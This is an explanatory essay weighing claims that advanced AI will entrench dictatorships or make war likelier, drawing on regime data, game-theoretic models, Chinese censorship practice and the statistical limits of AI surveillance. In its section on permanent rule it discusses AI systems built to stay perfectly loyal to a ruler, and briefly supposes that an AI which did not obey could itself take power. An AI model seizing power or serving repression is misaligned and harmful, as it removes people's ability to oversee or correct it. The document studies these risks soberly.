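# Whether advanced AI will bring authoritarian rule and war, and whether people want either

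## The claims, and how dictatorships fall and wars begin

Artificial intelligence (AI) lets governments search faces, messages and bank records on a scale that no police force could manage by hand, and armed forces are adopting it too. Political scientists, security analysts and AI researchers disagree about how this will affect government and peace. Some writers argue that AI helps dictatorships last longer and moves elected governments towards dictatorship. Some argue that it makes war more likely. Some also argue that ordinary people want a strong ruler, surveillance or war.

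Each claim can be true without the other two. AI could keep dictators in office without making war more frequent, and might even make it less frequent. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) points to several studies in which dictators who feared punishment after losing power were more likely to start wars, so a ruler whom AI made safer would have one less reason to start one. AI could also make war between two countries more likely without changing either government, by shifting power from one to the other or making each less sure of its rival's strength. The public could want neither dictatorship nor war and get both, because dictators do not need its consent and the people who order a war seldom die in it. A majority could also want a strong ruler in a country where AI changes nothing.

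An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a government that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg uses the judgements of several thousand experts to classify every country each year. Its latest report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Twenty-one countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The low point was 82 autocracies, in 2004. Much of the change since then is authoritarian drift, a gradual loss of free elections, independent courts and civil liberties. This drift happens in autocracies as well as democracies. The number of closed autocracies, V-Dem's term for the harshest type, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

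The standard figures on armed conflict come from Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), which lists 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen of them were classed as wars, meaning conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year. Most of the 65 were between a government and an armed group. Only eight were between states, but that is also a record, up from two in 2023.

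Neither count shows an effect of AI. The number of autocracies began to climb after 2004, long before any government had today's AI systems, and counting regimes cannot separate AI's effect from the effects of coups, political control of the courts or a bad economy. The Oslo peace research institute PRIO attributes the return of fighting between states to geopolitical rivalry, border disputes and regional escalation, above all in the Middle East. AI may still have contributed to either trend, but testing this would require comparing governments that use it heavily with similar ones that do not.

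### How autocracies end

When a dictator falls, the dictatorship often survives. After Islamist gunmen killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over, and the same group kept ruling by the same rules. The Shah of Iran's fall in 1979 ended a regime, but clerics replaced it with another autocracy. In Tunisia, after Zine Ben Ali fled in 2011, the elites who had backed him helped move the country towards democracy. Geddes and colleagues use these three cases to introduce a dataset of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules, many of them unwritten, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. On that definition, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than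 one in four leadership changes led to democracy.

How stable autocracies appear depends heavily on the measure. By the same researchers' estimate, treating every change of leader as a change of regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50%, while counting only transitions to democracy overstates how long they survive by 100%. The claim that AI entrenches dictatorship is best read as a claim about regime survival, meaning how long a ruling group and its rules for holding power last. This differs from both one leader's years in office and the amount of protest the regime faces.

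When an autocrat dies, the regime survives in the vast majority of cases, the political scientist Erica Frantz says in Swissinfo's *How do autocracies and dictatorships come to an end?* (2026). Senior figures back a successor because they took part in the repression and corruption and fear prosecution under anyone else. This suggests that waiting for a dictator to die is a poor strategy.

The dataset has nine headings for the ways a regime can end, which QoG's *Regime Failure*, an entry in a data catalogue at the University of Gothenburg, sets out. Four routes matter most for the argument about AI:

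- a coup, in which soldiers or other insiders seize power
- mass protest
- a lost election
- foreign intervention

Civil war, the collapse of the state and changes of the rules by insiders make up most of the rest.

In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (2020), Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright used an extended version of the data to count how often each route had worked. Forty-four autocracies fell between 2000 and 2017. Elections removed 19 of them and protests ten. Coups brought down about 9% of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, or roughly four. That leaves around eleven for every other route, including foreign interventions such as the US-led invasions that ended the Taliban's first government in Afghanistan in 2001 and Saddam Hussein's in Iraq in 2003. By contrast, coups ended about a third of the 198 autocracies that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, and protests about 16%.

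These numbers are less certain than they look. *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, a working paper from the same year by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), describes protests as tied with elections for the most common route, which does not fit a count of ten against 19. The dataset probably lists elections that an incumbent lost separately from elections that an opponent won when no incumbent stood, and the article adds the two together. Many of the elections also came during or after mass protest, as in Guinea in 2010 and Egypt in 2012, so whether a case counts as an election or a protest depends partly on how it is classified. The three authors conclude that protest has become the main threat to today's autocrats, and that seems right for the period they cover if those elections are included.

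Events since 2017 complicate this picture. Soldiers have returned to politics. In the annual survey of the American organisation Freedom House, Gorokhovskaia, Grothe and Slipowitz count nine African countries that have had a coup since 2019. Some of these coups, like Madagascar's in 2025, removed an elected government, so they don't count as the fall of an autocracy. Elections can still unseat an entrenched ruler. Viktor Orbán lost one in April 2026 in Hungary, which V-Dem had classed as an autocracy. Protests have become more frequent and fail more often, according to Frantz in the Swissinfo article, who suspects that social media bring out crowds quickly without building the local organisation that a movement needs afterwards. Even protests that remove a ruler may not end autocracy. Protesters drove out Sheikh Hasina in Bangladesh in 2024, yet Nord and colleagues moved the country into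 their lowest category, closed autocracy, for 2025.

A ruler could use AI cameras and message-scanning to keep crowds off the streets, but mass protest is only one of several ways dictatorships fall. These tools may do little against a foreign army or a disloyal general.

### The ruler's two standing problems

Dictators can rule without majority support, but they have to keep the backing of the small group that makes the important decisions and get thousands of other people to carry those decisions out. This creates two difficulties, both of which existed long before computers.

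*How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) describes an autocrat's work as knowing about threats, influencing what people do and influencing what they believe, and it puts knowing first because the other two depend on it. But as Frantz and colleagues point out, repression makes people less willing to tell anyone what they think, so the ruler learns little about the public mood. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly express a view they do not hold because of fear or social pressure. The ruler then cannot tell who is loyal and who is only afraid, and people who hate the government cannot tell how many of their neighbours feel the same. A protest can therefore grow much faster than either the police or the protesters expected.

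Rulers have found partial remedies. Even a rigged election gives them a rough measure of public opinion. Chinese censors often leave up posts about local corruption because the complaints show the leadership how local officials are performing.

The other problem is that dictators depend on people who may not obey. Before computers, surveillance required large numbers of them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees by 1989 and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues also cite a lower estimate of one spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships could match even that ratio, which was one to 5,090 in Saddam Hussein's Iraq and one to 10,000 in Hissène Habré's Chad. The Stasi still did not prevent East Germany's collapse in 1989 and 1990.

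Each of those employees might refuse an order, warn a friend or join a plot. A ruler who expands the security force to guard against protest also arms and organises more people who could carry out a coup. Rulers try to manage this risk by overpaying the security services, or by rotating senior people through their posts so that nobody builds an independent following. Overpaying is expensive, and rotation makes the services less competent.

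Rulers rely on two tools to control the wider population. Repression makes opposition riskier or harder, through arrest, censorship, bans on organising or violence. Co-optation buys support or acquiescence with jobs, services or money. Both work better when the ruler knows whom to target, which is why so much of the argument about AI concerns information. Random repression can provoke a backlash that strengthens the opposition, and favours are wasted on people who would have stayed loyal without them.

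Dragu and Lupu, in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, distinguish cracking down on a movement that has already mobilised from preventive repression, which aims to stop the opposition from organising at all. Preventive repression usually involves surveillance and censorship and less open violence. A very repressive country can therefore look calm, which complicates efforts to measure repression.

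### Why war is a puzzle

Wars kill people and destroy wealth on both sides, yet governments keep fighting them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two governments don't agree beforehand on terms that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a province, and a war would end with the border along a certain river. If they agreed on that border at the start, each would hold the same land and keep the soldiers and money it would have lost in the war. Even a state that expects to gain more from war than it loses would do better to get the same land without fighting. Nobody knows in advance where the border would end up, but that uncertainty makes war a gamble, which should make a deal more attractive to any government that dislikes risk.

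Some familiar explanations for war do not answer this objection. The absence of a world government explains why states are able to attack each other, but not why they fail to bargain. Saying that leaders sometimes expect to gain more from a war than they lose does not explain this failure either, because a bargain could bring gains with smaller losses.

Fearon finds two explanations for war that do hold when governments act rationally. The first is hidden information. A government knows more than its rival about its own forces and willingness to fight, and it has reason to bluff about both to get better terms. The rival therefore has little reason to believe what it hears, and the two may discover the truth only by fighting. One of Fearon's historical cases is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and a historian he quotes suggests that the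 Japanese army's deliberate secrecy may have been part of the reason.

The second answer is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it later. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise restraint, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong. A rival that foresees this may choose preventive war, fighting now rather than face a stronger opponent later.

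Both answers treat a state as one person weighing gains and losses. Fearon sets aside two other explanations, that leaders are sometimes irrational and that they may gain from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he says in a footnote that the second is very important in practice. That explanation also connects the claim about war to the claim about dictatorship, because a ruler whom voters cannot remove may find it easier to make others bear the losses.

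### Four things "the public wants it" can mean

Statements about public demand are hard to test because they can refer to at least four different facts.

The easiest evidence to collect is approval of a statement in a poll. A respondent who agrees that a strong leader would be good for the country gives up nothing by agreeing, and may be picturing an effective prime minister. In a dictatorship, the respondent may also be misstating their real view, which is called preference falsification. Willingness to make a sacrifice for an outcome is better evidence that someone wants it. Examples include giving up one's own privacy for more surveillance, abandoning a favoured party because it does too little to curb the courts, or supporting a war that one's own children would have to fight.

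Voting for the outcome has real consequences, but a single vote covers many issues. Someone can vote for a candidate because of prices or immigration and also get a weakened judiciary. Where elections are not free, the result shows even less about what voters want. In the Swissinfo article, Frantz notes that the vast majority of today's dictatorships hold regular multi-party elections. Frantz takes this as a sign that people in most of the world favour democratic government, so rulers find it worthwhile to imitate it.

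Not resisting is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, and the easiest to mistake for consent. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues count at least one anti-government protest of 50 or more people in 60% of dictatorships between 2000 and 2017. In the other 40%, some citizens may have approved of their government, but others may have been afraid of it, or may have wanted to march and assumed, perhaps wrongly, that nobody else would come.

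## The case that AI will entrench dictatorships

Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, argues that advanced AI would remove this limit. He fears that governments could use AI to watch and repress their citizens in ways "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow".

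Amodei is describing AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A government that controlled such a system could send armed drones to follow every citizen, break into computers, and make sense of everything people write to each other. Personal AI assistants could draw on years of contact with their users to shape their opinions. The system could also advise the ruler on strategy, a role Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck".

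Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is strong in AI and has an autocratic government and a surveillance state, but he also lists democracies and AI companies as possible abusers. He writes that he does not mean to convey certainty "or even likelihood". He has a stake in the question, because his company, Anthropic, supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. He defends this work as a way to resist autocracies.

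The fear is older than his essay. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes much the same danger, that surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons could let a small group keep control of a society, perhaps permanently. The fear has since reached mainstream policy institutes. In *KI als Risiko für die Demokratie*, a paper for the German foreign policy institute SWP, Voelsen and Schade (2026) warn that AI could promote digital authoritarianism.

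### From collecting data to stopping a protest

The argument describes a sequence that ends before any protest takes place:

1. The government collects messages, camera footage, location records and purchases.
2. It links each record to a named person.
3. Software reads the material and works out what it means.
4. The software picks out people who might organise others.
5. Police act before those people can meet.

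Governments can already carry out much of the first two steps. China has about 400 million surveillance cameras, according to the political scientist Rory Truex. Facial recognition systems that first appeared on a large scale in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority, are now spreading to most Chinese cities. Truex discusses these systems with Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two leading scholars of Chinese censorship, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*

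The third step used to be the bottleneck. A government could tap every telephone line, but it could not employ enough people to listen. When Roberts and Pan began studying Chinese censorship, large numbers of people were still reading social media posts one by one. Keyword filters are faster, but they find only the words on a list, so they miss euphemisms and flag innocent messages that contain a banned word.

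Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can respond to the meaning of a whole conversation. They work in many languages and on transcribed speech, and they can summarise a person's life from scattered records. Suppose a man tells his cousin that he will "bring the cake on Sunday" and buys a train ticket to the capital, and four of his friends ask for that Sunday off work. Each record looks harmless, and a keyword filter would ignore them all. A language model with access to all the records could flag a possible plot, but it could be wrong, because the five might only be planning a birthday party.

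Amodei expects this to go much further. He thinks a government could list everyone who opposed any of its policies, including people who had never said so. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes AI inferring the innermost details of every citizen's life from widely available information. The police could then "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow".

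This is preventive repression, and it appeals to rulers because warning five people is easier than dispersing 50,000 and leaves no footage of soldiers firing on a crowd. Roberts sees China shifting this way, as the authorities collect data on people with a history of dissent and try to predict when they will act. Automation may also give the ruler more honest information, since officials can hide bad news to protect their careers and a machine has no career to protect.

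It is less clear how much difference language models have made so far. Pan points out that China had mass surveillance and preventive policing before language models existed. They also produce enormous amounts of new text, so she does not know whether sorting through it all will become cheaper or more expensive. Parts of the third and fourth steps are in use. Leaked documents on the censorship systems that China exports describe software that scores people's online behaviour and flags some users as suspicious. Human analysts then review the alerts. A complete list of secret opponents has so far only been predicted.

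### Why better technology might favour the ruler

Opponents of a dictatorship can use new technology too. Social media helped protesters organise during the Arab Spring, and many people expected the internet to weaken dictators. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2021) uses game theory to work out what happens when the same technology makes both organising and repression easier.

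Their game has two players, a government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into preventive repression, and the opposition chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organising. They choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice first. The government stops the group from organising with probability *S(r)*. If it fails, the opposition brings it down with probability *G(p)*. The probability that the government falls is therefore:

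[1 − *S(r)*] × *G(p)*

The government's payoff is its probability of survival minus the cost of repression. The opposition's payoff is the probability that the government falls minus the cost of organising. Better technology, *t*, lowers each side's total cost and the cost of each extra unit of effort.

The two sides react to each other in opposite ways. A government that expects the opposition to try harder has more to lose by failing to stop it, so it represses more. An opposition that expects more repression thinks it is less likely to succeed, so it does less. Better technology makes both repression and organising easier. Both changes give the government reason to repress more. The opposition has a reason to do more, because organising is easier, but also a reason to do less, because it expects more repression.

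Dragu and Lupu prove that preventive repression always rises with technology in this game, and so does the chance of stopping an opposition group early. Opposition effort can rise or fall. The regime does not always become safer, however. In their worked example, *S(r)* = *r*, *G(p)* = *p*, and the costs are *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t*. The solution is *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²), which gives these results:

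| Level of technology (*t*) | Chance of stopping the group early | Chance that the group wins if not stopped | Overall chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

At first, better technology endangers the government. Past a turning point at about *t* = 0.58, it protects the government, even though the opposition keeps increasing its effort until *t* reaches 1. The optimists of the Arab Spring and today's pessimists could therefore both be right about different periods. But *t* has no real-world unit, so nobody can measure which side of the turning point a country is on.

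Dragu and Lupu also consider technologies that help only one side. If a messaging app makes organising easier but doesn't help the police, the government still represses more, because it faces a greater threat. In the worked example, its risk of falling peaks at 25% and then declines. The government is still worse off, partly because it has to spend more on repression, so it would prefer to ban the app. If a tool such as facial recognition helps only the government, its risk of falling declines from the start. A government that can choose which technologies to allow, as China's and Russia's largely can, should end up closer to this last case.

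The result depends on the assumption that the opposition's effort counts only if the government has already failed to stop it. Under this assumption, each side's reaction to the other favours the government, even when the technology itself helps only the opposition.

The model also assumes that the chance of stopping a group depends only on the government's effort, so technology can help opponents organise but cannot help them hide. If encryption or disguise made early detection less likely, the government's advantage could shrink or disappear. The model includes only one way for a government to fall. It leaves out military coups and foreign invasions, and it assumes that repressing harmless people does not create new opponents. It is a good argument that AI will increase preventive repression, but a weaker one that AI will make regimes last longer.

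### Censorship, chatbots and propaganda in China

China is the clearest example of these tools in use. Its internet companies once relied mainly on human moderators, but by 2023 the country had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for people to check. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin turned to software that analyses text, images and video as users post them, so that a platform can block a post before anyone sees it. Human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases, partly because people keep inventing coded language that is new to the software.

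Chinese censorship also reaches private messages. In September 2025 a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. It appeared on the sender's computer but vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tried the same phrase, and WeChat blocked it again. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, presents this as part of a system that AI now powers. But an ordinary keyword filter could have done the same, so the incident is better evidence of the reach of Chinese censorship than of what AI adds to it.

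It is also unclear whether AI has made control cheaper. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated that in 2019 China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance", the government's term for domestic security, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. Law doubts that the cost will fall much while the system needs human reviewers. But high spending is consistent with Dragu and Lupu's argument. In their worked example, a government's total spending on repression rises for a long time as technology improves, because the government buys more repression as it gets cheaper.

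A separate regulation covers chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August that year. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Companies have to enforce the government's standard, as they already did for social media. According to Pan, Chinese models stopped answering questions about censored people and events after the policy came out.

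Censorship can enter a chatbot at several points. Much of the Chinese text available for training has already been censored and contains propaganda, so a model can learn the official view without anyone deliberately adding it. Companies also add filters to the finished product. Pan was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan a family trip to the Great Wall. When the conversation turned to Mao Zedong, the app deleted the entire chat, including the ticket prices and opening times.

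The *Interim Measures* do not cover companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. This exemption could matter for surveillance, because a model trained to avoid politics may be bad at recognising dissent, and the exemption appears to allow uncensored models for internal use.

Roberts thinks chatbots may be easier to control than the web was, because information on the open web comes from millions of sites and accounts, while the best AI models come from a few companies. People increasingly go to these models for answers, much as viewers once relied on a handful of television channels. China can block ChatGPT and regulate the domestic alternatives, which most people will then use. Pan adds that if people use the same few models both to write and to learn about the world, whoever controls those models will have a great deal of influence.

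This advantage may not last. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of their models. Anyone with a copy and enough skill can retrain it to remove some of the political limits. Most people will probably just use the companies' apps, but a retrained model might still help a small group of activists even if few others use it.

AI also makes propaganda cheaper. Roberts describes how the Chinese government floods social media with distracting posts, especially in a crisis. Officials used to write many of these posts, but software can now produce them at almost no cost. Flooding works by making useful information harder to find, so it can succeed without changing anyone's mind.

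Amodei makes a much stronger claim about propaganda, that advanced AI could "essentially" brainwash many or most people into any desired ideology. The evidence for this is thin. Roberts says that studies of personally targeted messages have not found large effects so far. Pan doubts that the persuasive effects of AI in experiments will carry over to daily life, where many sources compete for people's attention. Neither point rules out what Amodei fears, since nobody has tested an assistant that works for the government and stays with someone for years.

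### Could every exit close?

Some writers go further and argue that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare observes that past totalitarian regimes ended through outside force, internal resistance or a failed succession, and says that AI might block all three.

Mass protest would become difficult if the police could find every organiser in advance. A ruler who didn't fear protests could ignore a lost election. An army of machines that obeyed only the ruler might end coups, because coups need soldiers. Foreign governments would be the remaining threat, and a regime with far better AI than theirs might be able to defeat or intimidate them. Amodei thinks such a lead could grow quickly, because each generation of AI can help to build the next. He doubts that nuclear weapons would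 reliably protect other countries, since AI might learn to locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch.

AI may entrench dictatorships even if no single power conquers the world. Amodei also describes a world like that of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers armed with AI cannot defeat each other but can each repress their own people.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could preserve a ruler's aims exactly, even after the ruler's death. A regime could store an AI system with those aims in many places and use error-correcting codes to keep the copies identical. For difficult decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original and follow the majority. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years, as long as nobody outside it was strong enough to interfere.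 A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could use a similar method for its whole workforce, repeatedly replacing its AI workers with new copies of one perfectly loyal model.

Finnveden and colleagues stress that they are describing what is feasible, not what is likely. Most dictatorships already survive a leader's death, since the ruling group usually stays in power. An AI that never dies therefore matters mainly for claims that a regime could last for centuries. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in office for only four more years.

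For all the exits to close, several things would have to be true:

- AI can do nearly all the work of governing, policing and fighting, including repairing its own equipment.
- It reliably obeys the ruler. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and an AI that did not obey could itself take power.
- The officials and engineers who run the system cannot turn it against the ruler.
- Citizens cannot get AI good enough to hide from the government or fight back.
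- Other countries cannot overthrow the regime, or choose not to.
- The system keeps the same aims after the ruler dies, while still adapting to new circumstances.

Clare puts the risk over roughly the next century at about 0.3%. He gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then attempts it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. He acknowledges that these are guesses. Raising the chance of success to 50% would bring the total risk to about 3%. He sets it low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist.

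The economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not shrink, and 25% if only one was left. Part of that difference follows from the definition, because a world government cannot exist alongside many independent countries.

A dictatorship could become much harder to remove even if it didn't meet all these conditions. If AI surveillance kept a regime in power for 60 years instead of 30, that would matter enormously to the people living under it, even if a war or coup eventually brought it down.

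## The case that AI cannot give dictators full control

To list its secret opponents, a government would need software that sorts everyone in the country into people to investigate and people to leave alone. The software would put some people in the wrong group. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that these errors prevent dictators from gaining full control, however good the technology becomes.

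Such software typically gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the police act. Lowering this threshold helps the police find more real opponents, but it also produces more false positives, harmless people whom the system flags as threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

Either error can hurt the ruler. When the police detain harmless people, they waste their own time, anger those people's families and show everyone else that obedience won't protect them. When they miss real opponents, those opponents can keep organising while the government's figures show a calm country. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between the two errors, tightening control until there is a backlash and then suddenly loosening it. Their main example is China's retreat from its zero-Covid policy after the protests of late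 2022. The example fits only loosely, because much of the anger was about lockdowns, which confined whole neighbourhoods regardless of residents' individual scores.

### Why rare threats cause so many false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99% accurate. Suppose this means that it flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else. It will probably find all ten threats, but it will also flag about 10,000 people who are not threats. Only about one in every thousand people it flags will be a threat.

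This happens because the base rate, the share of the population that really has the property the system looks for, is only 1 in 100,000. A system that flagged nobody at all would be right about 99.999% of these people, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether such a system is any use. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless people whom the system flags, is much more informative. If the system still finds 99% of the threats, lowering that rate changes the list like this:

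| False-positive rate | Harmless people flagged | Threats flagged | Share of the list who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | about 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | about 10 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | about 1 | about 10 | 91% |

As a rule of thumb, about half the people on the list will be real threats when the false-positive rate is as low as the base rate, which here means one error per 100,000 harmless people. The number of harmless people on the list also grows with the population. In a country of 1.4 billion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would list 140,000 of them.

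### Could better AI escape the problem?

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." That is true only if the error rate stays the same. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better system can reduce both. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million, the police would have a list of 11 people and could investigate them all in a week.

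Nobody knows how low the error rate can go, but the limit depends partly on what the records contain. If friends planning a birthday party and friends planning a protest leave the same records, no model can tell them apart without more information, such as a recording of their conversations. The police also want to predict some choices that people have not made yet. Whether someone joins a protest next month may depend on an arrest or a price rise that has not happened.

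Some error will therefore always remain. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a "perfect" police state is mathematically impossible, but a dictator could manage with an imperfect one.

A government could lower the error rate by checking every alert a second time. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that alerts pile up faster than human analysts can read them, but an AI checker might not have this problem. Suppose a second system also clears 99% of harmless people, and its mistakes are independent of the first's. It would cut the 10,000 false positives to 100, and a third such system would cut them to one. Together the three would still find 9.7 of the ten threats on average. The second system would read only about 10,000 files instead of a million, so the government could use far more computing power on each.

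This works only if the models' mistakes are independent. The 10,000 harmless people on the first list are there because something about them looks suspicious. They might include the birthday guests, or a novelist who has been reading about coups. A second model that reads the same messages will probably misjudge many of the same people. If it wrongly confirms half of them, 5,000 remain, and a third model of the same kind may remove very few more.

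A second check works much better if it brings in new evidence, such as a search of someone's flat or a report from an informer. Gathering that evidence costs more, and the suspect may notice. An AI agent that chatted online with each suspect might be a cheaper substitute. The base-rate argument is therefore a strong objection to searching a whole population with a system that is wrong 1% of the time, but it is much weaker as a prediction about every future system.

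### How repression spoils the data

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn dictators' urge to gather all information in one place from a weakness into a decisive advantage. Farrell (2023) disagrees in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, relying largely on work by the political scientist Eddie Yang.

Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so software that learns from their words sees few examples of dissent and becomes bad at recognising it. The software should therefore perform worse as a government becomes more repressive.

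*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) contains an early version of the idea. Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning based on the words that tend to appear near it. One set came from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, and the other from the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two sets linked different adjectives to ideas such as democracy, freedom and collective action. Baidu Baike is also far bigger, with over 27 million entries to the Chinese-language Wikipedia's 1.3 million, according to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024).

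Yang then tested a real censorship tool, a model that an unnamed Chinese social media company uses to judge political sensitivity. He used it to score 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the tool became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when censors need it most. In a crisis, people suddenly say things they have avoided saying for years, so the tool has been trained on few posts like these.

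Farrell writes that training the model on more posts from censored Chinese platforms barely helped. Training it on Chinese-language Twitter posts about similar subjects improved it significantly, because Twitter users had written things that Weibo users would not. Free countries may therefore be unintentionally helping Chinese censors.

Law is more skeptical of data from outside China. Political talk on Western platforms is often very different from the coded language people use inside China, and foreign workers hired to label posts may not understand the jokes. He cites simulations in which outside data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. This is compatible with Farrell's account, since outside data could help a great deal without removing all the bias. Law suggests that Chinese people who post on Western platforms should write as plainly as possible, to avoid giving censors new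 examples of coded language.

Yang's summary doesn't give the size of the fall in accuracy. A small fall might only mean more work for the censors, while a large one might let a protest slogan reach millions of people. The experiment also concerns only posts. Facial recognition seems unlikely to have a similar blind spot, though Truex wonders whether it might, because China has so few open dissidents to train it on. A camera that matches a face to an identity photograph needs no examples of dissent. The data problem affects software that has to judge what people mean or intend.

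Newer models have probably reduced this problem. Yang's results, which date from 2023 or earlier, came from a tool built for one task. Today's general language models are trained on huge amounts of uncensored text from around the world, and they can follow a written instruction to flag anything that mocks the leader, including new jokes.

Censorship still affects these models. Waight and Yang (2026) use China to show that state-coordinated media can change how AI systems behave outside the state's regulation, by changing the text they learn from. But a model that has learned the official view could still be good at recognising criticism of it. Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, which includes experiments on open-source language models, concludes that authoritarian politics both improves and limits AI as a tool of repression.

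Better AI models may not help a ruler much in learning opinions that nobody expresses. Rulers have long had this problem, which Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) analyses the resulting choice between sending out the security forces when there may be no threat and holding them back when the threat may be real. AI could ease the dilemma only if people's purchases, movements and private messages revealed what they avoided saying in public.

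### Evasion, false figures and bluff

People also change their behaviour once they know what the software detects. They wear masks, invent new slang, move to private chats or leave their phones at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. A model trained on data about last year's organisers will rely on habits that organisers have since dropped.

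Some people evade surveillance without meaning to. In the interview with Truex, Jennifer Pan recalls that on a visit to China the year before, about 90% of the women she saw on the street were wearing sun masks that covered most of the face. She thinks most of them wore the masks for their looks, but the masks also hide their faces from cameras.

Evasion has drawbacks. An organiser who leaves the phone at home is harder for friends to reach, and a slogan obscure enough to fool the censors may also confuse the people it is meant to rally. Molly Roberts adds that each successful evasion gives the government a reason to collect more data.

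Many people respond to surveillance by going quiet. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a mathematical model of when people speak out, predicts that more surveillance will lead to more self-censorship. It cites a study of Twitter users in Hong Kong, who deleted or restricted their accounts and removed old posts after a new national security law. This silence makes the government's data less reliable, but many rulers would accept that because it also stops opponents from finding one another.

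Officials distort the data too. If the leadership demands stability, Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, local officials may hide incidents and suppress alerts. If it demands vigilance, they may exaggerate threats to look diligent. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reason to overstate their reliability. The problem remains under automation because people with careers to protect still install the systems, choose their settings and report their results. The leadership may even trust their figures more because they came from a computer. A central government could avoid some of this distortion by collecting raw data directly, but it would still need local people to act on the results.

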